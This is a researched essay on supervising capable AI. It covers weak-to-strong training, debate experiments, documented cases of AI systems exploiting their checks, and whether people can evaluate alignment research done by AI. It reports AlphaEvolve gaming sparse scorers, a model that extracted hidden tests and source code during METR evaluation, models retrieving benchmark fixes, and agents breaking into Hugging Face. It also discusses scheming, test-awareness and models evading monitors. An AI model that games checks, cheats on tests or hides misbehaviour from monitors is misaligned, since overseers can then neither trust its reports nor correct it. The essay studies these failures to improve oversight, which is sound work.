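Debate tries to improve the judge's verdicts, whereas weak-to-strong training accepts that many of them will be wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and others, trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and showed that a weak supervisor can draw out abilities it doesn't have. This can work because the strong model may already be able to do the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task it is. Suppose a weak model labels programs as correct or faulty and makes random mistakes on a fifth of them. If a strong model can already tell correct programs from faulty ones, correctness may be the simplest pattern for it to learn from the labels, and it may then be right well over 80 per cent of the time. The weak evaluator would have elicited judgements that it could not make or check itself.

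*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also explains the effect as drawing out latent knowledge, and *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) proposes a new training method for it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. But the teacher must do well on new cases and estimate its own reliability accurately, and with too much training the strong model starts to copy the teacher's mistakes. Consistent mistakes are the most worrying. If the weak model accepts every program with confident comments, the pattern that best fits its labels is "my teacher would accept this", which is how Turner's evaluation-child thinks. The developer can't detect this by comparing the strong model with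 the labels, because copying the mistakes makes its answers match the labels more closely.

### Known answers and questions of value

The experiments differ in what the judge lacks, whether anything pushes the AI to mislead, and how the experimenters know who is right.

| Experiment | What the judge lacks | What pushes an AI to mislead | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The story | Instructions to defend a wrong answer | Readers with unlimited time |
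| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | The text, or the debaters' skill | The same, except where the AI chose its side | Existing question sets |
| Elasky and colleagues | Skill at programming and puzzles | Nothing, as each AI defends its own view | Program tests and puzzle solutions |
| Recchia and colleagues | Specialist knowledge | Nothing, as the AI simply makes mistakes | Factual questions with set answers |
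| Carro and colleagues | Specialist knowledge | Instructions to defend a wrong claim | Facts about each development |
| Wen and colleagues | Time | Rewards for approval | Readers with unlimited time, and full program tests |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Some skill at maths | Rewards for approval, and instructions in some runs | Reference answers |
| Engels and colleagues | General ability | Instructions to win | Answer keys, game rules and, in Wargames, a model acting as narrator |

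No AI in these experiments clearly had a reason of its own to deceive the judge. When the experimenters assigned the sides in a debate, they always gave one debater a wrong answer to defend and the other the right answer. A judge in a real dispute may face two debaters who are both wrong, or who cooperate to deceive her. The two training experiments come closest to Armstrong's worry, because the models found the judges' weaknesses without anyone pointing them out.

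All the experiments need questions with known right answers, since otherwise nobody could count the judge's mistakes. This limits which questions they can use. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous, and few questions about what is good would meet that standard.

For example, a council might ask two AIs whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. If one lies about how much water the reservoir would supply, the experiments give some reason to hope that the other can expose the lie. But the AIs might agree about the water and about how many families would have to move, and still recommend opposite decisions. No quotation or calculation could then show which was wrong. The judge might change her mind because she better understood what she cares about, or just because one AI argued more skilfully. Kenton and colleagues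 warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones in such cases than in maths. Experimenters could treat the considered opinion of most people as the right answer. But an AI that had learned to persuade the judge might persuade most people as well, and the experiment would count that as a success.

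## Observed cases of AI systems exploiting their checks

The experiments on weak judges used questions with known answers, but people who use AI for their own work rely on checks because they don't have the answers. When a system gets past such a check, somebody may notice and report it. These reports are good evidence that AI systems exploit checks in practice, but they seldom show how often, because nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed.

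### Loopholes in a mathematical search

Mathematics has some of the best automatic checks, and AlphaEvolve, a Google system, depends on them. It keeps a collection of programs, has a language model alter the more successful ones, and scores the new versions with another program that the user normally writes. The altered programs are usually searches themselves, each with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can. A single call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of candidates.

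In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it on several. It also exploited loopholes in the scoring, which the researchers call a "cheating phenomenon".

Some loopholes arose because a condition had to hold everywhere but the scorer tested it only at certain points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the scorer checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at all eleven points, although it is negative everywhere in between. With a finer grid, a faster wave would pass. The designer could admit only functions whose slope stays between −2 and 2, and require a value of at least 0.1 at every tested point. No point is more than 0.05 from a tested one, so the function can't fall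 below zero. But this scorer also rejects valid functions that come close to zero.

Other loopholes came from scorers that relied on cheap, unreliable language models. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of scorer is critical, and not only because of cheating. One of their problems asks for cylinders that all touch one another. The obvious score is the number that touch, but a score based on the distances between them guided the search better because it rewarded near misses. That score is less faithful to the original standard, which gives near misses no credit, but it is safe to use if someone counts the contacts at the end.

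The researchers added further checks of this kind in their work on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make such a set small in a finite space where each coordinate takes p values, for a prime p. AlphaEvolve found a way to build these sets in three dimensions for every p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. A second AI system, Deep Think, worked out proofs and formulas for their sizes. One formula, p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8, gives 53 of the 125 points when p is 5, which a computer can confirm by counting. If a formula matched the counts for several primes, the researchers had some confidence in the proof. When they wanted certainty, they had a third system translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

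In four dimensions, Deep Think produced no exact formula to compare with the counts, and its proof was too difficult for the third system, so the researchers had to check it by hand. The automatic checks stopped working as the results became harder, although the search still produced candidates.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI met the same difficulty on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean.

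OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. People also make sign errors, and none of these reports shows that the model was exploiting a check.

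In August OpenAI had published only ten results, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each came with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. If every family in the October release has one main result, about 156 of these have a Lean proof, roughly fifteen times as many as in August, and 216 don't.

The number of problems the model attempted affects what share of the unchecked results is likely to be wrong. If it correctly solved 300 of the 4,000 and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 2 per cent of the rest, then 74 of its 374 convincing proofs, about a fifth, would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues measured this problem of false passes with programs. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

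The manuscripts are slow to read. Infobae reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But people outside OpenAI have begun to write Lean proofs of some of the results. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) cites several of them.

### What a proof checker settles

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the definitions, but readers may still misunderstand what the statement means. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. Someone could therefore validly prove that two different numbers can have a difference of zero, and a reader who didn't know the convention would misunderstand the result.

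In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, as a written paper with a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the two and found that one lemma is stronger in the paper than in the Lean code, so the code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the comparison, still thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is probably true, but a mathematician who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof would be relying on steps that no computer had checked.

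A formal proof can also be listed under a theorem it doesn't prove. One family in the October release is about recovering two geometric structures together from measurements on part of a boundary. According to the references in *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem*, the Lean proof listed for that family instead covers a result about electrical conductivity that measurements can't determine uniquely.

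Even so, Lean greatly reduces what people have to check. They compare a statement and its definitions with what they meant, and the computer checks the proof. In October OpenAI also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework of modern physics, can be defined rigorously. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the 1,147-page proof is correct before releasing it.

### Three estimates of one model's ability

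Loopholes cause a different problem when a check is meant to measure what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software (METR, 2026).

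METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
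|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts a long task 20 times, with 6 honest successes, 8 honest failures and 6 attempts that cheat. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 43 per cent if the cheating attempts are left out, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. It completes the task more than half the time only under the last rule. An attempt that ended in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have succeeded honestly. Leaving these attempts out doesn't solve the problem, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

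METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It based its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other models on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the rate it observed may not apply to other uses.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. Developers who keep changing a model until their monitors detect no misbehaviour are also running a search, and the monitors evaluate its results. They may end up with an honest model or with one whose misbehaviour the monitors miss. In August METR reported that the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company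 Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored.

### Coding tests with mistakes in them

A check can also be wrong when nothing is trying to exploit it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, graded by tests that the model doesn't see. Three experts had reviewed each task before the set appeared in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, mostly tests that reject correct programs. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct program that used another name would fail.

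That makes 82 flawed tasks, or 16 per cent of the set. A programmer who solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, and the best models had reached 80.9. The true number of flaws may be higher, because the engineers looked only at tasks that the model often failed. That sample is good for finding overly strict tests, but overly lax tests would mostly be among the tasks the model passed.

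A test that is too strict scores correct programs far too low, which is the opposite of an exploitable error. Such tests favour models that have already seen the answers, so they do more harm than if they lowered every model's score equally. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the published fix or exact details for some tasks. One of these models, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it recalled the name of a required parameter from the software's release notes.

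OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 percentage points must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete program passes, and a model might pass others by remembering the published solution or looking it up.

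Opus 4.8 Max seems to have often looked up fixes when tested on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that in 63 per cent of its successes the model had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web, according to the software company Hyrax (2026). When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

These figures are also relevant to METR's problem. If Cursor had followed the usual rule and counted every retrieved fix as a failure, the score would have been about 32 per cent. That would have badly underestimated the model, which could evidently pass many of those tasks without looking up the answer. Rerunning the test with the loophole closed gives a much better estimate, although the 73 per cent may still include fixes the model remembered from training.

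AI can also help to find such flaws. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents investigated suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers identified 249. The biggest difference was in lax tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the AI-assisted review in only 4.1 per cent. The AI-assisted review was therefore weakest at finding the faults that a search can exploit, which are the most important ones here.

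### Verifier's law

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is more optimistic about automatic checks. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He considers a task easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the score tracks quality closely and ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

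Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, and its results support his claim, as does the amount of new mathematics with Lean proofs. He also points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. This is weaker evidence because, as he says, a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few such benchmarks to compare with those that are easy to check.

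More seriously, some of Wei's conditions also make a scorer easier to exploit. Fast checks that run in parallel let a search try more candidates, and a score that ranks them can guide the search towards a flaw in the scorer as well as towards a solution. The obvious safeguard is the condition that the score should track quality, but people usually judge this on ordinary candidates, where even the scorer that tests a function at eleven points would do well.

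Wei's own examples differ in how complete the check is. A sudoku solution can be checked completely. Another example is a website like Instagram, which Wei says any layperson can quickly verify is working properly. But a layperson can see only whether the photos load, not whether the site leaks her password. An AI trained on her approval would learn to make photos load, but its training would not reward it for protecting the password.

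Wei's law is therefore more convincing as a claim about scores than about true values. For a theorem in Lean, the score and the true value hardly differ once somebody has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores rose by 57 points in eight months, and nobody knows exactly how much of that rise came from better programming.

Wei suggests preparing better checks in advance, such as an answer key for a maths problem or a thorough set of tests for a program. This helps, but SWE-bench Verified was prepared this way and still had flaws after three expert reviews of every task.

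In most of these cases, people discovered the exploit because they had a stricter check to compare with the first one. METR could examine how Sol had passed a test, and a mathematician can evaluate a function between the tested points. There may be no stricter check for a persuasive but unsound research plan, so these cases don't show that AI systems exploit checks mainly where checking is easy.

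## Whether people can judge alignment research done by AI

A plan for making AI safe is hard to check because the people checking it haven't solved the problem themselves. Yet a leading proposal for aligning very capable AI is to have other AI systems do much of the research. Armstrong's second claim is most serious for this proposal. The AI searches for ways to align AI, and in his view anyone who could reliably recognise a solution would nearly have one already.

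### Leike's proposal

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made an early case for this approach in *alignment mvp* (2022). (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that is already useful.) He proposed building an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He argued that people may be unable to solve the whole alignment problem but may be able to build something that helps them solve it. The AI wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try more things at once. It also wouldn't need access to the open internet or have to tell people everything it knew.

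Leike finds it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with one. He asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of 1,000,000. Choosing the best idea this way is best-of-n with people as the evaluator, so the larger batch is also far more likely to contain an unsound idea that impresses people more than any sound one.

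He also pointed out that people need to evaluate alignment ideas whether they come from humans or AI. If people can't recognise a good proposal, even with AI assistance, they will struggle to adopt good proposals from human researchers too. The main downside he saw was that a similar system might speed up general AI progress more than alignment research.

A year later OpenAI adopted a more ambitious version. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at human level, and then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. The team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI.

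### How many convincing proposals are good

A critic replied to Leike under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum post that linked to Leike's essay. He objected that an AI that searches for strategies people find promising will also find strategies that fool them. The critic is evidently Wentworth, because he refers to his own post about "True Names", his term for definitions that hold up under heavy optimisation. His main opponent is apparently Christiano, since another reader contrasts the critic's approach with ARC's, and ARC is Christiano's research organisation.

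Wentworth asked readers to consider every possible ten-page document. Some would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator. He expected exponentially fewer to both look good and be good, because being good is a complicated extra requirement. In that sense, tricking the evaluator is much easier than doing good work.

Another commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 10,000 bits. Perhaps 2²⁰⁰ of them are proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ are proposals that would produce aligned AI. A promising proposal picked at random would be correct about once in 10³⁰ tries. Longer reviews would help. A quick review during training might let through 2³⁰⁰ proposals, while only 2¹⁵⁰ might convince Christiano after five years of thought. Even then, there would be about 10¹⁵ convincing proposals for every correct one.

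Christiano replied that the argument applies just as well to people. It would imply that almost all human work that looks like good alignment research is persuasive but bad, which he thought was only partly true.

Counting the possible documents doesn't show what a typical one is like unless we also assume something about how they were produced. Suppose a bus timetable lists 100 departures, and a passenger would find any of five times plausible for each. About 10⁷⁰ timetables would look right to her, but only one is right. The timetable at the bus stop is still usually correct, because the company copied it from its own schedule instead of picking a plausible one at random.

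The commenter who gave the numbers recognized that an AI that worked the way truthful researchers do would be fine, because such researchers explore only a tiny and mostly sound part of what people find persuasive. But something has to select for truth, and selecting harder for research that looks right won't do that.

Wentworth thought people judge alignment proposals partly by the thinking behind them. A researcher knows how she reached her own proposal and can trust that process. She can also explain her reasoning to colleagues, who have some grounds to trust it because a whole line of thought is harder to fake than a conclusion. He expected an AI to think so differently from people that it might find it easier to invent reasoning they could follow than to actually reason that way.

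The disagreement is therefore about how the AI arrives at its proposals. Suppose that 1 per cent of them are sound, and that reviewers approve all the sound ones and one in a thousand of the flawed ones. About 91 per cent of the approved proposals are then sound. If the AI trains on the reviewers' approval until they accept one in ten of its flawed proposals, the figure falls to 9 per cent, even though the number of possible documents is the same. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people accepted more wrong answers after such training, which suggests that this danger is real, though the judges had only minutes to decide.

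One participant suggested training the AI to imitate existing alignment research rather than to win approval. This removes most of the pressure to please reviewers, but an AI that only imitates may not do better research than the people it learned from.

Christiano agreed that in a short review, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work. He expected this to reverse quickly as reviews get longer and well-informed critics point out holes. Wentworth didn't think the evaluator's intelligence mattered much. Christiano found it implausible that evaluating work would be no easier than producing it at every level of skill short of near perfection, and Wentworth agreed that this was probably the crux of their disagreement.

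They also disagreed about what alignment research resembles. Wentworth argued that evaluation is easy in maths and physics because people there have found robust definitions of the things they study, whereas nobody has such definitions for alignment. Christiano answered that even a good definition is easier to recognise than to invent. A third participant brought up AES, a widely used encryption method. Designing it may have taken about a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good encryption method, and nobody has yet proved it secure. That fraction is a guess, but the example shows that comparing only the time it takes to write a proposal and the time it takes to check one can be misleading, because the checker may depend on decades of earlier work. Alignment is a young field, so its checkers have less earlier work to draw on.

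Leike seems to have joined the discussion too, since the writer of one reply links to another essay on his site as their own. He thought that unaided people would probably accept some bad proposals, though he wasn't certain of this for the first useful systems. Rejecting good proposals is less of a problem, because if reviewers turn down nine out of ten, the AI can produce ten times as many. He was more optimistic about reviewers who have AI help.

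### Judging the work and judging its source

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an evaluation output-focused if it examines a piece of work, and process-focused if it examines whatever produced it. For example, a reader can evaluate a physics textbook by trying to follow its claims, or by looking into its authors' reputations and its peer review.

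Most evaluation combines the two. In one of his examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't have made up an alibi like that. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's checks may catch a programmer's innocent mistakes but not faults he has hidden on purpose, so they are good enough only if she has reason to think he isn't hiding any.

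Output-focused evaluation requires reviewers who can recognise good work, alone or with AI help. Experts already disagree about which alignment research is good. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano, though both were honest humans. AI help may also have limits. A huge team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new string theory research, even if they split it into small tasks and listened to AIs debate it. But the AI in Carlsmith's plan only has to match the best human researchers, and he expects work at that level to be much easier to evaluate than superhuman work.

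Process-focused evaluation requires evidence that an AI that does well on work people can check will also do well on work they can't. Suppose researchers can grade answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. They can also use tools that reveal what the AI is trying to do.

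The physics test fails if the AI is scheming, meaning it only pretends to cooperate while it seeks power. Such an AI could do well on level 2 and sabotage level 3. The evidence is also weaker if the AI merely notices that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

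If people used an AI they suspected of scheming, they would have to rely almost entirely on checking its work, which Carlsmith finds frightening. Checking also wouldn't show whether the AI was holding back better ideas.

Some types of alignment research are harder to check than others. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research with a clear numerical target, such as lowering the rate at which a model cheats. He is also fairly optimistic about research that resembles ordinary science, where people can test an interpretation with further experiments. He worries most about conceptual research, such as developing an overall safety strategy, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophers and political thinkers work this way and rarely agree.

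Carlsmith's plan is to automate the testable research first and use it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest. For example, thousands of AI researchers could test new forms of debate. This seems sensible, but to test whether a form of debate works on conceptual questions, somebody has to know the answers to some of them. Carlsmith acknowledges that needing known answers makes some of the experiments harder.

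### Mistakes without sabotage

Bowkis, Buhl and other researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automating alignment research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if the AI isn't scheming. People would then release misaligned AI without realising it. The difficulty comes from what the researchers call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and which people judge with systematic errors. Irving, who helped to invent AI safety debate, is one of the paper's four authors.

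Even if every piece of research is sound, people or AIs may combine the pieces badly. Suppose a safety assessment relies on ten independent findings, each 95 per cent likely to be true. The chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent, so 95 per cent confidence in the assessment would be far too high.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to expect worse from AI:

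- Optimisation leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.
- AI systems are likely to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones.
- AI solutions may rely on arguments that people can't evaluate.
- AI systems that share weights, data and training may make the same mistakes.

The last reason matters because people often rely on repeated checks. If three independent reviewers each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three may miss it one time in ten. The unfamiliarity of AI mistakes makes human reviewers less effective, but it could also mean that people and AI catch different flaws and do better together.

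Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train AI to do fuzzy tasks reliably. The leading candidates for doing this are scalable oversight and training on easier tasks in the hope that good performance carries over to harder ones. They expect new difficulties in applying either method to alignment research.

Evaluation must be more reliable when people can survive fewer mistakes. Carlsmith notes that developers can try again if bad research ruins a training run, but they may not get another chance after wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. Leike, who now leads a team at Anthropic, is less worried about having to get everything right at once. He argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. The same article quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is easier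 than expected because people can learn from many failures. He expects progress to remain too smooth for any new model to gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, an evaluator that misses some flaws may be good enough, though people can learn only from the failures they notice.

People also have to decide what counts as misalignment before they can test for it. Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI assistant for the lethal dose of a drug and the assistant refuses to answer. It would pass a test that rewards refusals but fail one that rewards helping professionals. An argument published in 2026 treats specifying misalignment and testing for it as separate tasks. Developers can hand the testing to an AI fairly safely, because they can compare the results with a standard. When an AI revises the standard itself, they have no independent standard to compare the revision with.

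On this argument, people should hand over this task to an AI they can trust, even without full proof that it is aligned. They could trust an AI that predictably handled cases the rules don't settle and accepted correction. These conditions fall short of a complete solution to alignment, but people would still need evidence that an AI met them, and Apollo's experience suggests that this evidence may be hard to get.

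### A planner and its supervisor

People might get help from a supervising AI that develops alongside the AI it supervises. Christiano discussed such a scheme in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. In the scheme, a planning AI makes decisions, and people evaluate a random sample of them with the supervisor's help. The planner and the supervisor are parts of the same model and learn from the same data. Training rewards the planner for plans whose consequences people judge to be good, and the supervisor for answers people judge to be accurate. People have AI help in making both judgments.

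Alfour objected that the planner would eventually have to propose complex and possibly dangerous plans unlike any in its training, and asked why anyone should expect the supervisor to evaluate them well. Christiano asked why the planner would be able to handle such new problems if the supervisor could not. For example, if work on small software projects teaches the planner to design a national computer network, the same work might teach the supervisor to predict what the network would do.

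Alfour suggested that the planner would gain abilities by interacting with its surroundings, such as by using a calculator. Christiano answered that the supervisor would see the same results, and could also give the planner a low reward if using the tool seemed risky. Alfour then argued that the planner and its tools might become a larger system that is hard to align, even if the planner alone is safe. Christiano thought this only moved the problem elsewhere, because a good evaluation of the planner's actions would account for their effect on alignment. He asked how the worry differed from one about people, who also leave more and more of their thinking to computers. Alfour said it was the same worry in a more extreme form.

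None of this explains why the supervisor would fall behind the planner. Christiano's own research offers a better answer. It concerns cases where the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor doesn't use when answering questions. For example, the planner might choose a supplier for the network because that supplier's equipment is easy to break into. When asked about the choice, the supervisor might say that the supplier is cheap, because people have tended to rate such answers as accurate.

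Christiano expected training to correct a supervisor that was systematically wrong about which plans are risky. That works if somebody discovers the errors. If the people who rate the answers make the same mistake every time, training will teach the supervisor to repeat it. Christiano listed inadequate evaluation as one of the two main ways the scheme could fail. The other was a planner that behaves well in training but later pursues its own aims.

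### What automated researchers have done

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested automated alignment researchers on ten kinds of alignment failure and measured the results with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. It also tested whether the fixes damaged a model's abilities in maths, college-level knowledge and following instructions. For comparison, 28 people took part, all with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the relevant failure.

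As the title indicates, automated researchers can reduce failures of this kind. This supports Carlsmith's optimism about research with a numerical target, because people can see that a score has improved without understanding why the fix works. But the score is only a proxy for how a model behaves in real use. Suppose a benchmark measures how often a model agrees with false claims. A fix could improve the score by teaching the model to recognise the benchmark's style of question, and the model might still agree with false claims elsewhere. Comparing the AI's fixes with people's fixes on the same benchmark wouldn't reveal this, because the flaw would inflate both scores.

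The study lists several limits. It didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, and the fixes may harm abilities it didn't measure. The 28 people may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since those at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop better ideas. The results may also not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and the study cites Bowkis and colleagues on this point.

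To test research of that kind, experimenters could give AI agents the question behind an unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to judge the result. The authors could check far more than a score, because their own work on the question would have taught them which experiments matter and what a convincing answer looks like. People who assess an AI's solution to alignment won't have that advantage, because nobody will have answered the question before.
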